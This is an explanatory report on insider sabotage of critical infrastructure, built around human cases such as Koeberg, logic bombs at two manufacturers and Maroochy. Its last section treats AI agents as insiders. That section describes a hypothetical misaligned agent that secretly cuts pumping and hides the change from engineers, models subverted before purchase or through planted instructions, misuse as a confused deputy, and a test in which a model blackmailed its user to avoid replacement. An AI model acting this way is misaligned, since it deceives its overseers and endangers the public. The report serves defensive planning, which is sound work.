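# Insider Sabotage of Critical Infrastructure by AI Systems and the People Who Run Them

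## What counts as an insider, as sabotage and as critical infrastructure

Insider sabotage of critical infrastructure is deliberate damage to a power station, water network or similar facility by someone or something the operator already trusts. The insider is usually an employee or contractor, but an AI system can also be an insider once a company gives it a login and a task.

In an invented case, a water company runs a pumping station that supplies a town of 40,000 people. Once a month, a maintenance firm sends a contractor to service the pumps and update the software in the controller that starts and stops them. She has a badge for the gate, a password for the controller and eight years' knowledge of the site. In her last month, after a quarrel over pay, she adds a few lines of code to the controller that will shut the pumps down some weeks after she leaves.

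The water company is the *infrastructure owner*, the organisation that owns or runs the facility. The station is *critical infrastructure* because much of the town stops working without it. The controller is part of the station's *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes. The contractor is an *insider* because the owner has authorised her access, and a *malicious* insider because she means harm. Her act is *sabotage*, and the code is a *hidden destructive device* of the kind programmers call a *logic bomb*. A security manager's written description of who the contractor is, what she can reach and what harm could result is a *threat model*.

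### Critical infrastructure and the machines that run it

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a society. They may be publicly or privately owned. In the United States, government agencies run many of them and private firms run many others, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Even a small facility can be critical, because the sectors depend on each other. Pumping stations need electricity, hospitals need water, and power companies' repair crews need telephones. The same model of pump may well be critical infrastructure if it is a hospital's only source of water, but not if it fills a golf-course pond.

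The water company's office information technology (IT) handles bills, email and staff records, while its operational technology (OT) acts on the physical world. NIST defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, so it includes both the pump controller and the badge reader at the gate.

A controller of this sort often works in a closed loop. A sensor measures the water level, and the controller compares the reading with the level engineers have set and starts or stops the pumps to correct any difference. The cycle repeats without anyone approving each step. An error in the loop moves water, or at other sites heat, pressure or electric current, whereas an error in billing software produces a wrong bill that a clerk can correct. Wrong commands can damage equipment, false readings can mislead control-room staff into taking the wrong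 action, and a fault in a safety system can remove the last protection for people nearby. NIST lists possible consequences ranging from lost production to the release of hazardous material and the deaths of employees or neighbours. OT security therefore puts safety first and availability second, while office security programmes usually start with the confidentiality of data.

OT also ages slowly. NIST gives office equipment a life of three to five years and OT 10 to 15, sometimes more than 20. The owner cannot restart a pumping station as casually as a laptop: outages need planning days or weeks ahead, and every software change needs thorough testing. Support usually comes from a single vendor. (NIST is updating this guidance; NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened the revision in January 2026.)

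The owner therefore depends on visiting specialists whose work few of its own staff can check. According to *Malicious Insider Risk* (2025), a factsheet from the Australian government's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, outside firms that service IT and OT often get the same privileged access as regular employees, but their vetting, training and familiarity with the site's rules vary. Contractors like the one at the pumping station are common in this industry.

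### Who is an insider

For many years the British government defined "insider" narrowly. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), applied the term only to people who exploit, or intend to exploit, their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Such a person could be an employee, a contractor or a business partner. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what the vetting and supervision of staff can teach about AI, stays close to that older sense, defining an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Under either definition, the contractor was not an insider for the first eight years and became one when she decided to misuse her password.

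In May 2023 the same British body, by then called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), removed misuse from its definition of an insider. An insider is now any person who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Intent is now covered by a separate term, *insider threat*, which means an insider or group of insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. *Insider risk* is the likelihood and impact of harm from what insiders do or fail to do, and an *insider event* is the activity itself, deliberate or not. NPSA explained that honest staff also cause losses by mistake, and that a rapid literature review had found that most definitions were based on access and didn't mention malice. People had also been using "insider" to mean both the whole workforce and the few who turn against their organisation.

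Martin and Mercer object that under the new wording "literally everyone" is an insider. They have a point, because a manager can do little with a category that includes every current and former employee and every supplier. NPSA's training course *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* defines an insider as someone whose access would let them cause damage, whether or not they wish to.

American usage has also widened. An older government page, *Insider Threat Mitigation*, used a definition from the National Insider Threat Task Force that covered only people with authorised access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers people who used to have access and people with inside knowledge of the organisation. Its examples include repair staff, vendors, custodians and people who know a firm's pricing.

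The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes for nuclear sites, likewise bases its definition of an insider on access. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* defines an insider as an individual with authorised access to the site, its material or its sensitive information who *could* commit a malicious act or help with one. The IAEA's draft *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) specifies that this person does not need to have a motive. The agency calls an insider who acts with awareness and intent an *insider adversary*. An *unwitting insider* is someone whom an adversary exploits without their noticing. Vendors, inspectors and first responders count as potential insider threats if they have periodic access.

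Applied to the pumping station, the definitions sort people as follows.

| Definition | Honest contractor at work | Contractor who plants the code | Former contractor who keeps only her knowledge | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPNI, before 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Martin and Mercer | No | Yes | No | Yes, with "entity" in place of "person" |
| NPSA, since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CISA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
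| IAEA | Yes | Yes | Not on the wording | No |
| Usage from here on | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

From here on, *insider* means a person or system whose authorised access could be used to cause harm, and *malicious insider* means one who intends the harm. The Australian factsheet uses *malicious* in the same way. The broad sense of *insider* suits defenders better because they cannot see intent, and intent changes. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre warns that a loyal worker can quickly become disloyal once a grievance forms, so a list limited to malicious insiders would soon be out of date. Rules about badges and passwords have to apply to everyone who holds one. Adding *malicious* makes the distinction that Martin and Mercer want.

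A former contractor who comes back with only her memory of the site is an outsider with inside knowledge. She counts as an insider if her password still works, or if she did the damage before she left.

The official definitions in the table refer to persons or individuals, which excludes software. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive people. This report includes AI systems as well as people, which avoids having to decide first whether a program can betray anyone.

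The IAEA calls the licensed company the "operator", but engineers use the same word for control-room staff. In this report, "infrastructure owner" therefore means the company, and "*AI operator*" means the person who instructs or supervises an AI system.

### What separates sabotage from its neighbours

Sabotage is deliberate damage to, or disruption of, equipment, data or a service. It can be physical, as when someone wrecks a pump, or digital, as when someone deletes the code that runs it. Most of the hard cases depend on whether the damage or disruption was intended.

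Espionage takes information without disrupting operations. Suppose the contractor copies the station's control drawings and sells them to a man she knows wants to disable the station. The IAEA would class her as a passive insider adversary, someone whose only part in a malicious act is supplying information. Her act is espionage, and it becomes a contribution to sabotage when the buyer uses the drawings to attack the station. An owner who treats the sale as a security matter only after something breaks will be too late to prevent the damage.

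A thief wants the object he takes. If an employee steals copper cable to sell as scrap and the pumps stop for a day, the outage is a side effect, so the act is theft even if the town suffers as much as it would from sabotage. If he had taken the cable to stop the pumps, it would be sabotage even if he sold the cable afterwards.

Negligence is the hardest category to separate from sabotage. CISA counts noncompliance with maintenance procedures as sabotage when it is deliberate and intended to cause harm, but it also describes the negligent insider as someone who generally knows the rules and chooses to ignore them. A contractor who skips a pump inspection is negligent if the aim is to get home early and a saboteur if the aim is to make the pump fail. The maintenance log looks the same in both cases, so records alone will misclassify some cases in both directions. A mistyped setting is neither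 negligence nor sabotage, because nobody chose it.

An outside attack comes from someone without authorised access, though outsiders often work through people who have it. Suppose the contractor clicks a link in a forged email, and a stranger uses her login to stop the pumps. Only the stranger has committed sabotage; the contractor is an unwitting insider. If she had sold the stranger her password for that purpose, this would be collusion, and she would be a malicious insider. The two cases are hard to tell apart at the controller, because in both someone logs in with a valid password and stops the pumps.

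### A threat model for the pumping station

A threat model states who might attack what, with what access and ability, and with what result. It makes a vague worry specific enough for other people to check and plan against. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* reduces threat to the intent and capability of a hostile actor. For an insider, it helps to split capability further into access, knowledge and skill, because each calls for different defences.

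| Part | What it states | The pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might act, alone or with others | A maintenance contractor, alone |
| Access | What the actor can reach, on site or remotely | Gate badge and controller password |
| Knowledge | What the actor knows of the facility and its safeguards | Eight years on the site; knows how the company checks her work |
| Ability | What the actor has the skill and means to do | Can write and install controller software |
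| Intent | Whether the actor wants harm, and why | Revenge after a quarrel over pay |
| Target | The equipment, data or service at risk | The controller and, through it, the water supply |
| Consequence | What would follow, and for whom | The town loses water until staff can run the pumps by hand |

The owner can cancel the contractor's badge and password on her last day, but she keeps what she knows. Intent is the hardest row of the table for outsiders to fill in. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, alone or in combination, and a manager may learn which applied only afterwards. The table is still useful for planning with that row blank, because an honest contractor whose laptop carries an attacker's code would have the same access and could cause the same outage.

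The IAEA counts authority, along with access and knowledge, among the advantages insiders have. The contractor has little authority. A headquarters manager who rarely visits the site may still be dangerous, because staff there will carry out instructions that seem to come from the manager. A fuller model would give authority its own row.

The table doesn't give the probability of the attack. NPSA reserves the term *risk* for the likelihood and impact of a hostile act, and a threat model can be coherent even if nobody ever carries out the attack it describes. The nuclear industry's formal version of a threat model is the *design basis threat*, a description of the adversaries against whom engineers design and test a site's protection.

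### Hidden destructive devices and the delay they create

A hidden destructive device is a concealed physical object or piece of code that someone plants to cause harm later. An explosive charge is a physical example. The software form is the logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a date. "Destructive" here includes loss of service, so the contractor's code qualifies even if it destroys no pumps.

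Several things resemble a logic bomb but fall outside the definition. Cutting a cable is sabotage, but it does its harm at once. A design flaw can go unnoticed for years before it wrecks a machine, but nobody intended it. A backdoor, meaning a secret way into a computer system, gives an intruder access but destroys nothing by itself. A shutdown that an engineer schedules and records in the work log is not hidden. A harder case is undisclosed code, written by a supplier, that disables the pumps if the owner stops paying. The supplier may think of it as debt collection, but it counts as a logic bomb because it is concealed, is triggered by a condition and is meant to stop the service.

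All these devices delay the harm until after the act. The IAEA warns that an insider may stretch a malicious act over a long period, for instance by tampering with safety equipment well before the sabotage itself. At the pumping station, the contractor acts during a routine visit, when she is authorized to be at the controller. The harm comes weeks later, after she has handed in her badge and started work elsewhere. An investigator who checks only the people who visited on the day of the harm will miss her. Cancelling her password on her last day will not prevent the harm either, because the code runs without her access.

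The same delay gives the owner a chance to find the sabotage before the pumps stop, which a cut cable does not. The code is in the controller from the visit until the shutdown, and an engineer can find it in that time by comparing the installed software with the approved version.

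## Hidden destructive devices in recorded cases

### Four bombs at Koeberg

The Koeberg nuclear power station, north of Cape Town, was close to completion in December 1982 when four bombs exploded inside it. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked on the site, had planted them for the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement then fighting South Africa's white minority government. He had resigned and left Cape Town before the bombs went off. The explosions injured nobody. The ANC had wanted to strike before the plant received its radioactive fuel, so that no radiation could escape.

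Sources differ on the cost of the damage. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015) puts it at 450 to 500 million rand, citing the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which granted Wilkinson amnesty in 1999. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom that interviewed Wilkinson almost 32 years after the attack, gives $519 million, a figure that also circulates in South Africa as a sum in rand. The difference in currency hardly matters because one rand was worth roughly one dollar in 1982, and the higher estimate exceeds the lower ones by 4 to 15 per cent.

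Both sources put the delay at 18 months, but it is unclear which milestone was delayed. Unit 1 joined the grid on 4 April 1984 (Engineering News, *Koeberg marks 30 years of operations as SA mulls new nuclear chapter*, 2014), less than 16 months after the explosions. If that connection was 18 months late, it would have been planned for October 1982, before the attack. The figure may instead refer to commercial service, or to the plant as a whole, whose second unit entered commercial operation in November 1985.

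The government knew that the ANC saw Koeberg as a target, and the site had some of the tightest security in the country. But that security depended on vetting and monitoring the people inside, which failed in several ways. Wilkinson told the Center for Public Integrity that he got a job with access to some of the plant's most sensitive areas without a background check. He had also denounced the government and its nuclear programme over drinks at the site's recreation centre without raising any alarm. Before the attack, he took a copy of the plant's blueprints out of the country. The authorities never identified him as a suspect, which he attributed to being white.

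Much of this account relies on Wilkinson's word. Mac Maharaj, the ANC official who suggested that he carry out the attack, confirmed his part in it, but Eskom, the utility that built and runs Koeberg, did not respond to the newsroom's questions. Wilkinson is therefore the only source for the claim that nobody checked his background, and it is hard to know what a check would have found. He was a former university fencing champion who had served briefly in the army. His talk at the bar was a better clue, but still a weak one, since many South Africans despised the government and did not carry out attacks. Defenders can learn more from the access failures, which let an unvetted man move through the most sensitive areas and obtain the drawings.

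Maharaj said he preferred Wilkinson to a trained guerrilla because Wilkinson was more likely to reach the critical parts of the plant. An outsider's attack that year offers a rough comparison. A Swiss activist fired five rocket-propelled grenades at Superphénix, an unfinished reactor in eastern France. Two hit the plant and caused minor damage.

Eskom tightened security after the bombing. Its former chief executive Ian McRae said that the utility's investigation had also found a link to Baader-Meinhof, a West German militant group. Whether or not that link was real, owners tend to suspect outsiders first. Roger Johnston, a security specialist who spent years at American nuclear laboratories, told the Center for Public Integrity that plant workers have trouble accepting a colleague as a threat: "it's never my coworker".

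### Logic bombs at two manufacturers

The best-known software case appears in *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built the company's network alone and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that supported production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, a logic bomb he had planted earlier deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million, and some 80 employees lost their jobs.

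The study does not name the company, but it was almost certainly Omega Engineering of Bridgeport, New Jersey, a supplier to NASA and the Navy according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The losses and layoffs match those in *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*, Computerworld's report on the sentencing of Omega's former administrator, Tim Lloyd. Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to repay over $2 million, and the heaviest penalties in the study are also 41 months and $2 million. After the jury found Lloyd guilty in May 2000, the judge set the verdict aside because a juror worried that a television report about an unrelated computer virus had influenced her. An appeals court reinstated the verdict in October 2001.

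The logic bomb alone does not account for a loss of that size. If someone else had held a second copy of the software, the company could probably have restored production and lost only some days of work. Keeney and colleagues report, apparently about the same man, that the colleague who gave him the tape, the company's only means of recovery, was the human resources manager, who was already involved in the plan to fire him. The person who runs a system should never be the sole keeper of its backups, and a pending dismissal is a reason to check who holds them.

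Davis Lu's case shows the limits of the usual advice about departing staff. ITPro's *Insiders don't need to break in* identifies his employer as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. Lu had worked there as a software developer since 2007. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's network. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*. On 9 September the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop. The same day another piece of his code, the "kill switch", locked out thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers, and that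 August the court sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

Damian Garcia, a consultant whom ITPro interviewed, called incidents of this kind "completely preventable" and urged companies to shut down access immediately when someone leaves on bad terms. That helps against a person who plans to log in again, but Lu's code was already on the network. Bruce Jenkins, a security chief at the software firm Black Duck, gave ITPro advice that fits the case better. He recommended telling the security team about a dismissal in advance, so that it has time to watch the systems the employee could reach. The company also had a warning, because the crashing code came five weeks before the lockout. Staff discovered Lu's activities while investigating the crashes, and traced the malicious code to a device using his login and to a server that only he and other developers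 could use. An unexplained crash on a system that an aggrieved employee can alter is a reason to search for other changes he has made.

Neither of these bombs interrupted a public service. They show that the method works against companies with ordinary business networks, but its effect inside a water or power company's operational technology can only be inferred.

### Maroochy, where nothing was waiting

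In early 2000 an engineer sabotaged the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, by repeatedly sending it commands himself over about three months. He had supervised the installation of the council's radio-controlled system for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the firm. He then applied for a job with the council, which turned him down in January. Later that month the system began to malfunction. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) lists lost communications, pumps that staff could not control, false alarms and altered settings at the pumping stations.

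The council suspected faulty equipment and brought Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check everything, but the faults continued. The system kept no logs, so investigators could see little until they added a logging program in early February. On 16 March they confirmed that a person was responsible but did not know who. Ten days later, while field crews were running the pumps by hand, about 800,000 litres of untreated sewage overflowed into an open drain in a residential area and then into a tidal canal. Police stopped the engineer's car near one of the council's radio stations on 23 April and found equipment for communicating with the system. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on the incident, and Hunter Watertech spent more than 500,000. Faults did not return to their normal level until October.

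Idaho National Laboratory calls this an insider attack, although the engineer's authorisation had ended with his job. He is a borderline insider by this report's definition, because the control system still accepted the equipment stolen from his former employer.

Because the engineer planted no device, he had to come back for each act of sabotage. That gave the police repeated chances to catch him, and the intrusions ended with his arrest. Wilkinson, by contrast, was far from Koeberg when the damage came. But the council also had no device to find and remove. After 16 March everyone knew the faults were deliberate, yet sewage still overflowed. In January the council lacked two safeguards it needed, a record of the commands its pumps were receiving and a control system that would reject equipment that had left the contractor's hands.

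### The 2005 study of 49 incidents

Keeney and colleagues looked for patterns in insider behaviour that individual cases cannot show. They studied 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, drawn from news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. They included an incident if a current or former employee or contractor had deliberately misused access to the systems of an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, mainly to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. Separate reports covered fraud and theft.

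For each incident, the researchers worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigative files and court records, and interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, and one of the insiders. They could not answer every question for every case, so each percentage covers only the cases with an answer.

Eighty-five per cent of the insiders held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. A specific event or series of events set off 92 per cent of the incidents, most often a dismissal (47 per cent), a dispute with an employer (20 per cent) or a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent. Wilkinson had a political cause and his colleagues gave him a farewell party, so he would not have stood out on any of these measures.

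Sixty-two per cent of the insiders planned the harm in advance. Preparation was visible in 47 per cent of cases, and in 27 per cent it was technical: building and testing a logic bomb, tampering with backups, or installing a backdoor. The study doesn't count logic bombs separately, so its closest figure for hidden destructive code is the 27 per cent, which is probably too high because it also includes backup tampering and backdoors. In 31 per cent of cases someone else, usually a coworker, knew something of the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

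Coworkers did not always report what they knew. One network manager had watched his colleagues through a webcam, which they dismissed as what one might expect of a "weird tech guy". They also feared for their own jobs after recent changes in management. After the company dismissed him, he told a former coworker that he still had ways into the network and would use them to bring it down. The coworker told no one, and the attack shut down the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The vice president of information services first heard about the threat during a conference call for the study.

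Hidden code also complicates recovery. After one administrator's code deleted the files on three company servers, an outside consultant spent five days helping to restore them. Two days later, the servers lost their files again in the same way. The first repair had restored the files but left the destructive code in place, and the consultants did not find it until the second visit. The company put its total loss at $237,550.

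Of the insiders, 43 per cent still had authorised access when they attacked. Another 26 per cent had left, but their employers had never disabled their access. The remaining 31 per cent got in after their employers had disabled their access, some by using a colleague's password or an account they had created earlier. In about a quarter of the incidents, a checklist for departing staff would therefore have closed the easiest route, but it would not have affected current employees' access.

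People outside the security staff detected 71 per cent of the incidents. Customers noticed 24 per cent, supervisors 20 per cent and other non-security staff 51 per cent. These figures overlap because several people often noticed the same incident. They usually noticed the damage; 63 per cent of the incidents came to light through an irregularity in information or a system, and 42 per cent through a system failure, with some coming to light through both. The table gives the study's other main figures.

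| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Insider was a former employee or contractor | 59% |
| Insider had a technical job | 86% |
| Insider received system administrator access when hired | 57% |
| Insider received other privileged access when hired | 33% |
| Insider had a previous arrest | 30% |
| Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behaviour | 80% |
| Insider had told others of grievances, ill feeling or a wish to do harm | 58% |
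| Insider used only simple methods | 61% |
| Insider used a compromised account | 60% |
| Attack came entirely through remote access | 56% |
| Attack came outside normal working hours | 58% |
| Insider tried to hide identity, actions or both | 76% |
| System logs helped to identify the insider | 70% |
| Organisation lost money | 81% |
| Attack affected business operations | 75% |
| Attack damaged the organisation's reputation | 28% |
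| Insider faced criminal charges | 90% |

The study covers only incidents that reached the press, a court or the Secret Service, and it warns that these may not resemble the rest. Companies often keep quiet about insiders because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is weak or the publicity would hurt them. The charge rate of 90 per cent is partly a result of using court records, which contain people who have already been charged. The detection figures have a similar problem, because sabotage that an owner mistakes for a breakdown never enters the sample. This nearly happened at Maroochy, where the council might still blame the equipment if the engineer had stopped in February.

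The mix of sectors is a bigger limitation for anyone running a power station, because none of the incidents came from energy or water. Information and telecommunications accounted for 63 per cent, government for 16 per cent, and banking and finance for 8 per cent. Food and public health accounted for 4 per cent each, and the defence industry and postal services for 2 per cent each. Of the 46 organisations whose size is known, 19 had 100 employees or fewer. Across all organisations, 42 per cent lost $20,000 or less. The typical victim was more like a small internet company than an electricity utility, and the insider usually damaged data rather than machinery.

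The study also has no comparison group, so nobody can tell from it how likely a difficult employee is to become a saboteur. Four out of five insiders had worried somebody beforehand with behaviour that included lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work, but many harmless employees are also late and argumentative. Screening for criminal records would have missed the 70 per cent of insiders who had never been arrested. Keeney and colleagues conclude that malicious insiders have no demographic profile, and recommend attention to specific behaviour such as threats and attempts to obtain other people's passwords.

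The study identifies weaknesses that real saboteurs have used: accounts left active after employees departed, shared passwords, backups held by the wrong people, and threats that nobody reported. Each of these could exist in a water company, but the study cannot show how often they would lead to sabotage there. Estimating that rate requires risk modelling.

### An unexplained radio in a solar inverter

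The Koeberg bombs had an obvious purpose, but the purpose of many suspicious components is harder to determine. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American specialists who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters that were not listed in the product documents. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. One of the two people who spoke to Reuters said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

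The evidence in that report is thin. Both people were anonymous, they named no manufacturer, and they did not say how many devices the specialists had found. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the specialists had examined, so nobody can calculate what share contained the devices. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to understand fully what their equipment could do. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it opposed stretching the concept of national security and smearing China's infrastructure achievements.

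An undocumented radio in an inverter has at least three possible explanations. It could be part of a deliberate means of attack. The paperwork could be wrong, for example because the manual describes an earlier version of the circuit board. Or the manufacturer could have included the radio for convenience, perhaps because it fits one board to several models or wants a cheap way to diagnose faults remotely. Inverters commonly allow remote access for updates and maintenance, so only the radio's absence from the documents is strange.

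Even on the worst interpretation, a radio alone is more like a backdoor than a hidden destructive device. An investigator could look in several places for evidence that it is part of something worse.

| Question | Suggests a defect or convenience | Suggests a means of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What can the part affect? | Fault reports and meter readings | The inverter's output, or whether it runs at all |
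| Which units contain it? | Every unit of the model, wherever sold | Only units for certain customers or countries |
| Is it in use? | It has no power or no working network connection | It contacts an undisclosed party |
| What do the supplier's records show? | The design files list it and the customer manual omits it | The design files omit it too, or the supplier denies that it exists |
| What does its software do? | Diagnostics and documented updates | Undisclosed commands that damage or disable equipment |

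A connection to the inverter's controls is weak evidence of intended sabotage, because legitimate maintenance often needs one. Shipping different hardware to one country's customers is stronger evidence, since a manufacturer saving money on parts has little reason to do so, although local telephone networks sometimes require it. Undisclosed commands to damage equipment would come closest to proving intent. Failing to find such commands would be much weaker evidence that the device is harmless, because a later update could change what the software does.

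Even solid evidence of sabotage would not establish who was responsible. One insider in the 2005 study altered his employer's main product, a communications interface, so that it would begin corrupting transmissions more than six months after he left. This would have looked like a defect to a customer, and the manufacturer could have denied sabotage in good faith. Another insider planted a logic bomb, which never ran, and falsified the records to make it look as if his supervisor had planted it. An unexplained part in an inverter might have come from the manufacturer, one of its employees, a subcontractor or someone who handled the equipment on its way to the buyer.

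An infrastructure owner can block an unapproved communication link before anyone has answered these questions, because the link is a security problem whether a spy planted it or a technical writer carelessly left it out of the documentation. Removing every affected inverter is expensive and may reduce the power supply that the owner is trying to protect, so that decision requires evidence of what the part does as well as evidence that it is there.

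## When the insider is an AI, or a person using one

Suppose the water company gives part of the contractor's old job to an *AI agent*, an AI system that can use tools to do things like run code or change settings. The agent has its own login to the controllers, which it uses to read the water levels and adjust the pumps. It also books repairs. One night the pumps stop, and the log shows that the command came from the agent's login. The manager still doesn't know whether anyone wanted the town to lose its water. There are five possible explanations, which differ in who intended the harm and whose access was used to cause it.

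| Case | Who intends the harm | Whose access does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious AI operator | The person instructing the AI | The AI's, sometimes together with the person's own |
| Compromised AI | An outsider who has subverted the AI | The AI's |
| Misaligned AI | No person; the AI departs from what its developers and owner wanted | The AI's |
| Mistaken AI | Nobody | The AI's |
| Unwitting helper | Whoever directs the AI, or no person if the AI is misaligned or mistaken | The helper's |

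The cases overlap. An unwitting helper is a way of reaching the equipment, so that case always involves one of the other four explanations too.

### Five explanations for one stopped pump

A malicious AI operator uses the system as a tool. Suppose a billing clerk is angry about a missed promotion. His login only opens customer accounts, but the company lets all its staff send requests to an AI agent that can stop the pumps, and when he asks it to stop them, it does. Security engineers call this pattern a *confused deputy*, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for him. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write, includes a similar example, in which an agent that installs software updates also deletes security records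 at the request of an employee who has no authority to delete them. This kind of attack most weakens the separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can do it alone, because the agent gives the clerk both the access and the skill he lacked to stop a pump.

A compromised AI serves an outsider. For example, a criminal group might corrupt an agent before a water company buys it. The agent works well for four months, then shuts down the pumps when the group wants it to. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this *model subversion* and distinguishes it from *model sabotage*, in which an attacker makes a model worse at its work. Subversion is hard to catch with the checks that an owner makes on what it buys and installs. Comparing the installed software with the approved version won't expose a model that was corrupted before purchase, because the approved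 version is corrupted too. Engineers also can't find the bad behaviour by reading the model like code, because it is spread through the numbers that the model learned in training. Attackers can also subvert an agent after installation, by planting instructions in the messages or documents it reads.

A misaligned AI can cause harm without an attacker. For example, a water company might tell its agent to keep the electricity bill down. The agent starts turning the pumps off for part of each night, which leaves the upper streets dry, and hides the change so that the engineers won't reverse it. Misalignment weakens testing before deployment more than any other defence, because the agent may behave well until it meets a situation that the tests did not include. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this case an *agentic insider threat* and concludes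 that no test before deployment can detect it. That is true only because the survey's definition excludes every system that a test would catch. Some misaligned systems will fail their tests, so owners still benefit from testing.

An AI can also do damage by mistake. For example, an engineer asks the agent to drain the tank at Mill Lane for cleaning, and it drains the one at Mill Road, which is in use. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each action, but after several hundred correct requests the engineer on duty tires and stops reading them closely. Martin and Mercer similarly argue that people may rely too heavily on a system that is nearly always right and so miss a rare but serious falsehood. CISA counts unintentional harm as part of insider threat, so an owner should plan for such mistakes too.

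Misalignment and mistakes are hard to separate in practice, and the Australian guidance counts misread instructions as misalignment. A rough test is whether the agent would stop if someone corrected its information. The agent that confused two tanks would stop, but the agent that was saving electricity would not, because it already knew that the upper streets were dry.

In the last case, the agent needs a person to do the physical work. It picks a plumber from the company's list of contractors and sends him to close a valve. The guard lets him in with a genuine work order, and he closes the valve without knowing that it supplies the hospital. He is what the IAEA calls an unwitting insider. Vetting and gate checks do little against this, because he is honest and his papers are real.

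Safety planners can easily overlook this route. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, with NPSA's guidance on insiders. The researchers had expected the safety case to cover an AI that influences employees, helps a malicious employee gain skills or opens the company's systems to someone else, but it covered none of these. The safety case was a research exercise for a company called RobotCorp, and the researchers thought the omission might be reasonable there. They wrote that in real safety engineering it could mean the planners had chosen the wrong risks to study.

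### Nine ways to compare people and AI systems

Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders more systematically. They take six variables from the case histories of human insiders, argue that all six make sense for AI systems, and add three more, which are vulnerability, physicality and accountability.

| Variable | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality: how deliberate the harmful act is | Knows the act is illicit and does it anyway, or causes harm unwittingly | May follow a harmful design or instruction, or develop the behaviour without either |
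| External influence: how far someone else directs the act | A foreign state or criminal group can recruit, trick or coerce | An outsider can manipulate or redirect the system |
| Covertness: how well the insider hides | Hides to avoid being caught, sometimes for years | May be harder to detect because it is fast and its workings are unfamiliar |
| Timing: when the tendency to do harm begins | Before joining, after joining (the usual case) or on leaving | Before or after deployment |
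| Access: what the insider can legitimately reach | Tends to grow as old permissions outlast old jobs | Often broad from the first day, because the system processes large amounts of data |
| Competence: the skill to do harm | Depends on training and experience | Much faster than people at some tasks, poor at others |
| Vulnerability: how open the insider is to manipulation | Fraud, false information and pressure all work, and psychologists have studied why | Manipulation works too, for reasons that researchers understand less well |
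| Physicality: the power to act on objects | Has hands | Mostly works through control systems, though robots are narrowing the gap |
| Accountability: whether anyone can punish the insider | Courts and employers can | Nobody has settled who should answer |

Some of the variables are correlated. Hiding an act usually means the insider intended it, and an insider with a capable foreign sponsor will probably be more competent. The journal version of Martin and Mercer's paper, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), drops competence from the list.

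Martin and Mercer also changed their account of when insiders turn hostile. The earlier version included people who turn hostile as they leave an organisation, and they thought an AI was unlikely to do the same just because its owner was about to retire it. The journal version has no leaving phase for people or AI. It also mentions a test in which a model blackmailed its user rather than accept replacement, although they call the test contrived.

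Hidden destructive code that an AI agent had left in a pump controller, like Davis Lu's "kill switch", could still do damage after the company deleted the agent. This is a good reason to disagree with the earlier version, which also doubts that AI systems could go on causing harm after removal. A company that retires an agent under suspicion should therefore search the agent's past changes, as it would after dismissing a system administrator.

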